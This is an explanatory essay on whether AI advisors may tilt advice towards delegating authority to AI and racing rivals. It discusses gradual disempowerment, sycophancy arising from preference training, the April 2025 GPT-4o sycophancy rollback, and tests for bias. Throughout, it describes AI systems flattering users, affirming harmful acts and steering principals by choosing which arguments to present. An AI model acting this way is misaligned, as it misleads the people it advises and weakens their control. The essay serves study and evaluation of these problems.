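# Why AI advisors may favour more delegation to AI and harder competition

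## The hope that AI advisors will warn us, and the doubt about it

People who run companies, laboratories and governments can now ask an AI system for advice on almost any decision, including whether to hand work and authority over to AI and how hard to compete with rivals who have already done so. An AI advisor is an AI system that people ask what to do, and whose answer takes effect only if a person acts on it. The advisor's principal is the person or organisation it serves.

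Suppose the board of a company that sells spare parts for farm machinery learns that its main rival now lets an AI system run its online sales division. The system sets prices, orders stock and decides which customers get credit, and the managers who used to do this have moved elsewhere or left. The chair gives the company's own AI system the accounts and asks whether the company should do the same, and how soon. The company is the principal, and the system that answers the chair is the advisor. Delegation means letting AI make decisions that the company's managers made before. The head of operations wants a year's trial in which managers approve every large price change, while one director wants to skip the trial because the rival will not wait. Skipping it for that reason would be racing, which means giving up safety, caution or control to stay ahead of rivals. Delegation and racing can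 happen separately, but a rival's example puts pressure on a board to do both at once.

The company's AI only advises, because prices do not change until the directors vote, whereas the rival's system acts by changing prices itself. Advice can leave more or less for a person to decide. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* distinguishes attention signals, which flag a decision as important without recommending anything, from action signals, which prescribe a step. Both count as advice, because a person still has to act on them.

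How much protection that human step gives depends on how the directors use it. Thomson Reuters, in a blog series on AI as an executive advisor, warns that executives who expect one authoritative answer from AI can easily ignore the advice they dislike and exploit the advice they like. Conversely, a board that approves every recommendation unread has already delegated its decisions to the AI, even if the minutes record them as the board's own. Advice to delegate also deserves particular care because mistakes are harder to reverse. Managers can correct a bad price the next week, but if the board wrongly replaces the managers with AI, the people who would have noticed the mistake have gone.

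### Gradual disempowerment

One company's choice about one division matters more when seen as an instance of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society as AI takes over the work and decisions that gave people that influence. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" contrasts this with the more familiar picture of AI risk, in which AI systems suddenly outmanoeuvre people or betray them in concert. In the paper's account, people can lose influence without a coordinated bid for power by AI systems or a sudden jump in capability. AI becomes a more competitive substitute for people in one role after another, including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship.

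The thesis depends on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. A government needs citizens to work, pay taxes and staff its offices, and a company needs employees and customers. That need gives people leverage, because they can strike, resign, protest or refuse to buy. On this view, such leverage has kept economies and states roughly in line with human interests, and it weakens when institutions need people less, even if the laws stay the same. Rentier states, which live on oil or mineral revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens, are a partial precedent.

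The thesis's most important claim for AI advisors is that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. People could still lose influence even if every system were intent-aligned, meaning that it tried to do what its principal wanted. One reason is competition. Each board that follows its rival may get the lower costs it wanted, while together these decisions produce an economy with little use for people, which no board wanted. Another reason is that organisations, more than individuals, develop and deploy AI. A system can faithfully serve a company's growth while the company serves people less well than its founding documents suggest.

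Parts of this worry predate the term. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans and human enfeeblement among the hazardous social conditions that could raise the risk of human extinction. They also questioned whether studying delegation only between one person and one system was adequate.

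Some critics doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans, and treats the idea as a useful way to think about those two risks. If that is right, someone keeps control wherever AI is well aligned, and has strong reasons to find out in advance what a handover to AI would do.

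### The case for relying on advisors

Optimists answer the thesis by arguing that people who can build capable and aligned AI can also train it to give advice. They can ask it what would follow from a proposed change in how a company or a country governs itself. If it forecasts that the change will leave them powerless, they will choose a different arrangement. The parts company's advisor, for example, might forecast that within three years nobody on the staff would understand the sales system's contracts well enough to overrule the system. The board could then keep a team of managers who do understand them, or hand over pricing but keep control of credit.

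Optimists don't need to assume much public spirit, because shareholders, directors and officials generally want to keep the power they have. A company meant to enrich its shareholders does not serve them by making them powerless or getting them killed. Optimists therefore expect people to keep explicit control of most organisations and to insist that the AI systems running them be honest with whoever is in control. When a forecast turns bad, those people can vote to change course. If a few organisations go astray anyway, everyone else's advisors should be able to spot it, and courts and governments can respond. Optimists take seriously the danger that some leaders may delude the public to grab power, but they find it much harder to believe that very powerful people would let their own organisations delude them before they had thought to ask for advice.

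Optimists concede one large exception, for problems that several parties must solve together. A more ambitious version of the hope is that these could be solved too if everybody had an AI representative looking after their interests. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* on the online forum LessWrong, one of the researchers behind the thesis replied that even fully aligned personal representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. In a collective action problem, each party does better by taking one course, although all of them would do better if they all took another. The directors of the parts company might accept that an industry without human managers will be worse for everyone and still calculate that they would lose their customers if they alone held back.

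In climate policy, accurate warnings have not been enough on their own. Governments have had detailed scientific assessments of the harm for decades, yet their joint response still falls short of what those assessments call for. Optimists reply that a good advisor does more than forecast. Someone who hears that a bad outcome is coming will ask what can be done about it, and the advisor may suggest forms of agreement between rivals that nobody has tried. This is possible, but the advisor would have to do much more than the original argument required, and the rivals would have to listen too.

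### Why leaders may not ask, or may not listen

Defenders of the thesis also dispute that leaders direct their institutions. They argue that a chief executive or a prime minister mostly does what the institution requires, which for a company is to grow and for a state is to keep its power. Within those limits, leaders pursue their own aims, respond to outside pressures and avoid gross harm to the people they nominally serve. In return they receive status, money and a share of the power. Much of this bargain is unconscious, so a leader can sincerely believe that she is doing what seems best. She may never ask whether a change will disempower her, because she is thinking about how to hit next year's targets. Leaders can also hold formal authority without making many of the decisions. The British state does much of its work in the name of the King, who decides very little of it, and a board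 could likewise keep the right to overrule its sales system but rarely make the decisions itself.

A fair reply is that shareholders today understand little about the inner workings of the companies they own, yet the companies still pay them, and people willingly buy shares. Owners of AI-run companies might likewise understand nothing and still collect the profits. If so, the more likely danger is that a small group of owners ends up with most of the power, which is bad for nearly everyone else but different from humanity as a whole losing control.

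Another objection is that once AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, a firm that waits hours or weeks for people to reach a considered decision may not survive against one that does not wait. Optimists answer that they claim only that people will ask for advice, not that every decision should go through a person. In their view, a loyal and very capable AI could make the daily decisions so long as people still decide who benefits. The objection is therefore strongest against human approval of prices and orders, and weaker against a single decision about who will control a division, which a board can spend a month on. But control may never come up as a single decision. The parts company could hand over pricing in March, stock in June and credit in the autumn, each time for good local reasons and too quickly for anyone to ask where the sequence leads.

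Competition may also change who makes the decisions. Directors who turn down a profitable handover to AI because it would weaken human control could be replaced by people who accept it, including people who feel more powerful as they delegate more of their decisions. Defenders of the thesis add that ideologies welcoming AI takeover and arms races are gaining ground, and they point to companies and states that put being first to superhuman AI above being careful. This evidence is thin, because it shows that some powerful people reason this way but not how many do, or whether a plain warning from a trusted advisor would change their minds. A thought experiment about two competing teams, only one of which insists on keeping humans in charge, is meant to sharpen the competitive argument, but much of it depends on how much that insistence disadvantages the team.

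An AI advisor that faithfully serves the preferences of people who lack foresight will not necessarily warn them of what they have missed. Some would rather avoid disruption, or not examine a cherished belief too closely, and a loyal advisor might respect that. What people want also depends on how the options are presented. Handing a company's sales division to AI, for example, might cut costs this year but leave nobody able to run the division five years later. An advisor may sway the directors by choosing which consequence to put first, without lying to them and while still giving them what they said they wanted.

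Both camps mostly argue about what people will do with good advice. Optimists accept that an advisor might deliberately mislead its principal or make no real effort, and they regard that as plain misalignment. They say less about an advisor that tries honestly and still leans slightly but consistently towards more delegation and harder competition. With such an advisor, the hope of a warning would fail and the directors could not easily notice, because they would have asked the right question and received a reasonable-sounding answer.

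### How developers make and sell a chat model

Most of the AI systems that people consult for advice are chat models. To make one, a developer first pretrains a large neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. In the process, the network learns facts, styles of argument, and common opinions about technology, business and rivalry. At this stage it can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions, so the developer trains it further on sample conversations to make it respond as an assistant. In preference training, people, or models used in their place, then compare several answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they rate higher. Many developers also train the model on tasks with checkable results, such as computer programs that must run. The developer sells the finished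 model by subscription or by the amount of text it processes, sometimes through another firm that adds its own brand and standing instructions. Usage figures, renewal figures and customer complaints influence what the developer changes in the next version.

Something could tilt the parts company's answer at each of these stages. Preference training may reward agreement, so if the chair's wording shows that she would like to follow the rival, the model may produce reasons for doing so. This is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want to hear, beyond what the user's views and values justify. Training may also leave a model with a pro-AI bias, so that it favours AI-related options over matched alternatives by more than the facts support. Even without such a bias, a model that misjudges what AI systems, including itself, can reliably do may recommend a handover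 that will go badly. The supplier has a commercial interest in reliance, meaning how far clients act on the advisor's output without checking it independently, because clients who rely on a product more tend to pay for more of it. The market may also select for aggressive advice if companies keep the advisors whose clients gained ground on their rivals and drop those that urged restraint. "Follow the rival" may still be the right answer for the parts company, and a competent and loyal advisor with no stake in the matter might well have given it.

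## When advice to delegate or race is biased and when it is sound

Advice to delegate is not in itself evidence of bias, since the rival's system may set better prices than the parts company's managers can. Competing hard can also be right, for example when a rival is about to sign the only wholesaler in a region, so an advisor that always urged caution would serve such a company badly.

To judge whether advice is biased, we need to compare it with a disinterested baseline, which is the advice that a competent and loyal advisor with no stake in the answer would give on the same facts. This baseline can favour one side. If letting an AI set prices would suit nine companies in ten, the baseline is to recommend it to those nine, and an advisor that recommended it to only five in ten would be biased against AI. The baseline can also differ from what is best for society, because a loyal advisor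 serves its client.

A single answer rarely shows whether an advisor is biased, because good advisors disagree about hard cases. Bias is easier to see as a pattern over many cases.

### Following the client and tilting for everyone

Advice can depart from the baseline in two ways. The advisor can tell each board what it hopes to hear, encouraging keen boards and discouraging wary ones. It can also push every board in the same direction, regardless of what the board hopes to hear.

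Suppose a tester has the files of 100 companies that are considering a handover like the parts company's. The tester submits each file twice, once with a note from a chair who leans towards delegation and once with a note from a chair who leans against it. The advisor endorses delegation in 80 of the 100 submissions where the chair leans towards it and in 40 of the 100 where the chair leans against it. Suppose also that a disinterested advisor would have endorsed it for 45 of the 100 files.

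The leaning gap is how much more often the advisor endorses an option to people who lean towards it than to people who lean against it, on the same facts. Here it is 80 minus 40, or 40 percentage points. The general tilt is the distance between the advisor's average rate and the baseline. With two groups of equal size the average is 60 per cent, so the tilt is 15 points towards delegation. Two other advisors with the same baseline show how the measures come apart:

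| Advisor | Endorses to those leaning towards | Endorses to those leaning against | Leaning gap | General tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor in the example | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 15 points |
| One that only follows leanings | 65% | 25% | 40 points | 0 |
| One that only tilts | 60% | 60% | 0 | 15 points |

The groups need to be equal because a supplier that looks only at an advisor's overall endorsement rate cannot separate the advisor's tilt from its customers' enthusiasm for delegation. If three-quarters of the example advisor's real clients lean towards delegation, it will endorse delegation 70 per cent of the time, 25 points above the baseline, although the advisor itself has not changed.

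Fixing one fault can also make the other worse for some clients. Suppose the developer trains the advisor to ignore what the chair wants but leaves the tilt alone, so that every board hears "yes" 60 per cent of the time. Keen boards get better advice than before, but wary boards get worse advice, because the advisor's readiness to agree with them had been offsetting its tilt. Their rate rises from 40 per cent, 5 points below the baseline, to 60 per cent, 15 points above it.

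### Why part of the gap can be legitimate

A chair may know things that aren't in the file, for example that two of the best sales managers are about to resign. Her leaning is then evidence, and a good advisor should give it some weight.

Suppose delegation would suit 45 of 100 companies with similar files, and boards have a modest sense of which companies those are. Of the boards it would suit, 60 per cent lean towards it, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Delegation would then suit 27 of the 49 companies whose boards lean towards it, or about 55 per cent, and 18 of the 51 whose boards lean against it, or about 35 per cent. An advisor that endorsed delegation at those two rates would have a leaning gap of 20 points without any sycophancy. On these invented figures, half of the 40-point gap in the example would be legitimate, but the general tilt would still be 15 points.

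In the example, the tester wrote the chairs' notes, so the leanings carried no information, but the advisor had no way of knowing that. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that one should judge such a shift by the support available when the model answered, whether or not the new answer is correct. They gave four recent models factual questions along with a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but they followed apparently reliable sources even more often.

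This makes it harder to remove sycophancy without also making an advisor ignore useful information. In the same experiments Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. That lower rate does not by itself make Opus 5 the better advisor, because it also adopted the suggestions of reliable sources only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5, and some of those suggestions would have corrected its mistakes. A board would not want an advisor that ignored the chair's news about the resignations along with her enthusiasm. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise deserves.

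Advice can also lean one way because of what the principal values. The owners of one company may want the highest profit before they sell it in three years, while a family that owns a similar one may want to employ the same people for another generation. The right advice for each may differ even if the companies' accounts are identical.

However, an advisor can respect someone's values and still recommend against what that person leans towards. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two in a study of 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. A questionnaire identified which of two competing values each person ranked higher. One AI advisor then recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values, a second recommended the same option for reasons the person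 cared less about, and a third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. When people chose which advisor to ask, they picked the third most often, in 40 per cent of choices, though that preference weakened when they considered using the advisors for new tasks. The study concerned private dilemmas and inferred people's preferred options from their values, so it is weak evidence of how a board would react to advice against the option it prefers. It does suggest that respecting a client's values is a weak excuse for always agreeing with the client.

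### How unbiased advice can still favour delegation

Sometimes advice to delegate follows from the question asked. In the LessWrong discussion of gradual disempowerment, a defender of the thesis proposed a contest between two teams of humans and AI, A and B. Both start with humans in charge, and whichever team has more power after a week survives. The humans in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in B ask for the same, provided they are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicts that A will survive but its humans will no longer be in charge.

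Humans can lose control even if neither AI is biased. If human approval slows a team down, an honest advisor asked only how to gain power will tell the humans to let the AI decide without them. An advisor with no stake in the outcome would say the same. The humans lose control because they asked only for power, in a contest that the weaker team does not survive.

A sceptic in the discussion replied that nothing shows the contest is winner-takes-all. Both teams might survive, and then the question is how much power B loses relative to A, and whether that loss happens once or continues. He offered a revised version with two AI companies, where B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. If people can already build AI that does what they want, B's AI can pursue power just as A's does and still leave the long-run use of resources to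 humans. B's condition then puts it at almost no disadvantage, and B wins nearly half the time, even if the winner takes all.

If people cannot yet build such AI, the condition sets B back further. Suppose B spends a month on safety work that has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. B then wins with its humans in charge only if it has a head start of more than a month, which happens in a third of cases, and the safety work succeeds. Its chance of doing so is one in six. This is a large setback, but it happens only once. The two sides disagree mainly about whether keeping humans in charge sets a competitor back once or every week. Both the thought experiment and the simple picture of a race in which any delay is fatal assume an answer to this.

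An advisor to the parts company can give biased advice by accepting a description of the contest without checking it. If the chair writes that the rival will destroy the company unless it acts now, advice to delegate may follow logically. A sound advisor would check whether the company is likely to lose a few customers or the whole business by running a year's trial.

### Four tests for bias

Reversing the stated leaning is the cheapest test, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, applied a graded version of it to 18 models and 349 propositions. For each proposition they wrote prompts from users who seemed to believe it to different degrees, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. AI judges then estimated the probability that each prompt implied (v) and the probability that each reply implied (c). The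 researchers fitted the line

log-odds of c = α + β × log-odds of v

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α allows for the fact that some propositions are more plausible than others. The score is the average β multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. Claude Fable 5 scored about zero when users asked questions in conversation but 19 when they gave it a task that took the claim for granted, and every other model's score rose in the same way. A tester who only asks "should we delegate?" might therefore miss a bias that appears when the chair writes "draft our plan to delegate".

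A reversal test can detect a leaning gap but cannot show how much of it is legitimate. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, narrow this down by asking each question with no opinion attached, with an unnamed person's opinion, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. Any extra shift in the last version comes from the opinion being the user's. Some of that shift may be reasonable, since a chair usually knows more about her company than a stranger does. The reversal test's larger weakness is that it cannot detect a general tilt, because an advisor that endorsed delegation when advising 60 per cent of each group would pass.

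A tester can check whether an advisor favours AI by replacing the AI option with a matched non-AI one. The parts company's file might propose handing the sales division to an outside firm staffed by people, with the same price, error rate and notice period as the AI system. If the advisor recommends the AI system more often than the firm, its preference is at least partly about AI itself. Researchers have made such comparisons between jobs in AI and similar jobs elsewhere. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies the same idea to politics by pairing left-wing topics with right-wing ones and scoring how differently a model treats them.

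The options being swapped are hard to match. An AI system, unlike a sales firm, can copy itself overnight, so a difference in treatment may reflect a real difference between the options. Requiring equal treatment of unequal options would itself create bias. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large human evaluation of AI answers, participants complained about one-sided answers but also about answers that gave both sides equal credit when the evidence favoured one. The swap also fails to detect an advisor that favours delegation too much in general, since it would recommend the outside firm just as strongly.

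Comparing the advice with recorded outcomes comes closest to measuring the baseline. A tester could collect past handovers, give the advisor only what the boards knew at the time, and see whether the handovers it endorsed went better than the ones it opposed. This can expose a general tilt that the reversal test misses. But records can't show what would have happened to the companies that delegated if they had waited. Records that cover only a year or two would also miss the slower loss of people able to run the division. Testers can't use client satisfaction as a substitute for outcomes either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that even a perfectly rational user will become overconfident if an AI system picks examples to fit her hypothesis and she takes them for independent evidence.

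Finally, a tester can change who profits. One version of the file might name the advisor's own supplier as the seller of the sales system, while the other names a competitor. If the advisor endorses its supplier's product more often, that suggests a conflict of interest, provided that the advisor has no good reason to think the product is better. An equal rate proves less, because training could have led the advisor to favour all AI products, which would benefit its supplier even if the advisor ignored the seller's name.

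All these tests are harder to interpret when a decision has no correct answer. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, wrote 20 business dilemmas in which both options were defensible. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it or halt production. A small Llama model chose the option closer to developers' usual aims, such as safety and honesty, 49 per cent of the time before its maker trained it to follow instructions and 89 per cent of the time afterwards. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors to the dilemmas where a model had favoured that option. The pressure changed the Llama model's majority answer in 20 of 30 cases before this training and 5 of 57 after it. It changed a small Claude model's majority answer in 1 of 60 cases.

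These results point away from racing, although the models were small and the dilemmas were not about handing decisions to AI. They also show that training can produce a strong general tilt, but not whether that tilt is a bias. The untrained model's 49 per cent is not a neutral baseline, because a weak model that barely understood the options would also choose each about half the time. Reasonable people could defend either option, so anyone who calls 89 per cent too high or too low is partly stating a view about how much safety a company should give up for money.

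## Agreeing with principals who want to hand decisions over

The harm a sycophantic advisor does depends on how far it shifts its answers towards what the principal wants and how much those answers change the principal's decisions. Strong evidence shows that AI models shift their answers in this way. The evidence that this makes decisions worse is mixed, and nobody seems to have tested it on decisions about handing authority to AI.

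### What counts as sycophancy

An advisor can agree with the parts company's chair without being sycophantic, because she may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses what users say about the world, their wishes or themselves when it should correct or question it. They measure it by classifying the user's claim (for example, as valid, refuted, contested or unsupported) and then examining the model's response. An advisor that agrees with the chair that the rival's prices have fallen is accurate if the sales figures support her. It is sycophantic if it agrees that the new system won't need supervision when nothing in the file supports that claim.

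A model can also flatter someone without endorsing a false claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. In their example, a user says she thinks she did something wrong, and the model replies that she did what was right for her. The reply contradicts her words but validates her. An advisor might similarly tell a nervous chair that her doubts show how carefully she leads the company, without examining those doubts.

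Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) defines sycophancy more loosely, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. This definition is less useful for judging advice, because it would count a model as sycophantic even if it told the truth, so long as it did so only to win approval.

Sycophancy is different from politeness, which is a matter of tone. An advisor can praise the chair's preparation and still tell her to reject the handover, while a dry memo may be sycophantic if it gives five reasons for what she wants and none against it. Sycophancy is also different from deference to the principal's values. An advisor can justifiably give different recommendations to principals with different values, but should give them the same facts. A sycophantic advisor would change the facts too, telling keen owners that such systems rarely fail and reluctant ones that they often do.

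A sycophantic advisor changes its answer to suit the person it advises, rather than trying to change that person's mind. If a board's chair was wary of delegating, an advisor that tried to persuade every board to delegate would press her hardest, but a sycophantic one would help her find reasons to wait. Sycophancy can also persuade, if the advisor's agreement makes the chair certain of something she had only half believed.

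### How preference training can reward agreement

Preference training needs more comparisons between answers than people can make, so developers usually train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of two answers people would choose. This model can then score any number of new answers in place of people.

Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56 times in 100. They may do this without meaning to reward flattery, because they can't check the facts and the agreeable answer seems more helpful. The preference model learns to score agreement slightly higher. The assistant can then get a higher score by agreeing whenever two answers are otherwise equal, so the raters' slight preference can become a regular habit in the assistant.

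Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a bonus in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted the model

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

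where φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level, α is the weight that people seem to give the feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. The model predicted 71.3 per cent of choices that it had not seen before. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted people's choices, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness.

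The five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested behaved as one would expect after such training. They praised an argument more if the user said she liked it and criticised it more if she said she disliked it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, their accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these figures are weak evidence of how sycophantic current advisors are, but the study remains the usual starting point for explaining where sycophancy comes from.

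A further experiment suggests why hard questions may be the worst affected. Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared well-written answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if the correction also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. People who compared the answers without looking anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Whether a company should hand over its sales division to AI is a similarly hard question, because a rater can't quickly check the answer.

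Preference training is probably only part of the cause. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and training on sample conversations must have contributed. Choosing answers with its preference model made some kinds of sycophancy less common, while reinforcement learning made others more common.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a weaker preference for agreement than the simple explanation suggests. In three datasets, they calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 points in votes on a public website that compares models, and 1.5 points in a dataset that samples people from five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims,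 the website's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while people in the five-country dataset slightly favoured disagreement. A model trained on data in which agreement is mostly deserved could still learn to agree when the user is wrong, but the researchers didn't train one to find out.

Developers now often use AI judges in place of human raters, and the judges' instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. A small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases after training on criteria that emphasised such values, and in 36.9 per cent after training on criteria that emphasised the opposite. The effect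 is small, and the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. When values were picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

Information about the client can matter more. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before her question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. It rose by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, users who signalled that they were not open to disagreement received inappropriate agreement 34 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the most open users. A chair who has made up her mind therefore risks meeting less resistance from an AI advisor than one who is open to disagreement, even though she may need it more.

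### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions overnight. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

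The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had rated thumbs-up and penalised it for those rated thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

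Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it sided with the users. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a release even when the user figures look good. User ratings have a further weakness when the advice is about delegation, because the chair can press a thumbs-up within seconds, while the harm from losing the managers may take years to appear.

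### What agreement does to people who ask for advice

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 11,587 requests and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the action in 39 per cent of cases, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the posts were selected because the community had decided that they had. They endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Because the human rate for the selected Reddit posts was zero, the overall figure of 49 per cent is probably an average of differences in percentage points, not a relative increase.

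The gap between AI and human advisors doesn't depend on Reddit, which may make humans look harsher than they are. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, but Cheng and colleagues report that their result also holds against the judgments of paid online workers. Maier and colleagues had ordinary people and an AI model advise others in live chats, and 87 per cent of the AI advisors affirmed what the person planned to do, against 47 per cent of the human advisors.

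Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, publishing their analysis plans beforehand. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who received affirmation felt more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively.

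People who received affirmation rated the advice as better and trusted the advisor more. In the real conflicts, they were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence. A neutral, machine-like tone did not protect them either. People who thought the advisor was objective were more strongly affected, which is a concern for a board that consults an AI system because the system seems independent of the company's politics.

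These experiments compared affirming advice with critical advice and had no group that received no advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Suppose a person would rate herself 5 out of 7 for being in the right without advice, 5 after affirmation and 4 after criticism. The experiment would record a one-point difference even though affirmation had not changed her rating. The results therefore show that affirming advice leaves people surer of themselves than critical advice does, but not that it leaves them surer than no advice would.

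### Why choices can move the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing group. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing savings, sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and choosing how much tedious work to take on. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

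The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It raised 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their average choices differed by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's choices are spread. The chat narrowed this difference by 0.22 standard deviations, with each group moving about 0.1 towards the other. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent had expected the difference to grow.

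One likely explanation is that people already know the arguments for what they want to do. Suppose the chair has thought of four reasons to delegate and none against. Her advisor lists five reasons for, including her four, and three against, which is close to the proportions in the experiment. She learns one new reason to delegate and three against, so a memo that favours delegation may still make her more cautious. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat also made people's answers more accurate, which fits the idea that they learned something.

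Sycophancy still removed almost all of the benefit. When the chatbot was told to build confidence, 77 per cent of its arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62 per cent for the ordinary chatbot, and choices were about as far apart as they were without any chat. The selection of arguments predicted this better than flattery did, so a board should worry more about which considerations its advisor leaves out than about flattery.

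Conlon and Schwardmann also asked whether the market is likely to make advisors more sycophantic. They sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the chatbot told to build confidence, and they found no significant upward trend since 2024. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could easily be chance. These results are compatible with the preference for affirmation in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. People may prefer an advisor that agrees with them to one that tells them off, but not want one that agrees even more than today's models do.

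Maier and colleagues studied a single decision about real money, with 572 people in different roles. The deciders could win £97 in a lottery and chose beforehand how much of it to give to a malaria charity. They gave £25.80 on average after talking to an AI model, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice. These differences were not statistically significant, even though people found the AI model's advice much more convincing. The study was too small to rule out an effect of the AI, since the figures are compatible with a fall of about £10, or a third of the average donation.

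In the same study, the AI model gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts when asked directly how to split the money. When it advised people and suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. It seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. Asking an AI system whether a company should delegate may therefore be a poor way to predict what it will tell a chair who has already revealed her preference.

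The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Cheng and colleagues measured how people felt about their own conduct and what they intended to do, while the other two studies measured choices. Cheng and colleagues' participants also had their self-respect at stake, and outsiders mostly thought they had behaved badly, whereas few people have much pride invested in forecasting an invented company's earnings. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity or ego.

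A board's decision about delegation could resemble either kind. A chair who has never thought about automated pricing may learn a lot from an advisor that favours her view, because it will still mention risks that are new to her. But a chair who has promised investors an "AI-first" company has her reputation at stake, and the same advisor may make her more certain that she was right.

### When a principal says "I want the AI to decide this"

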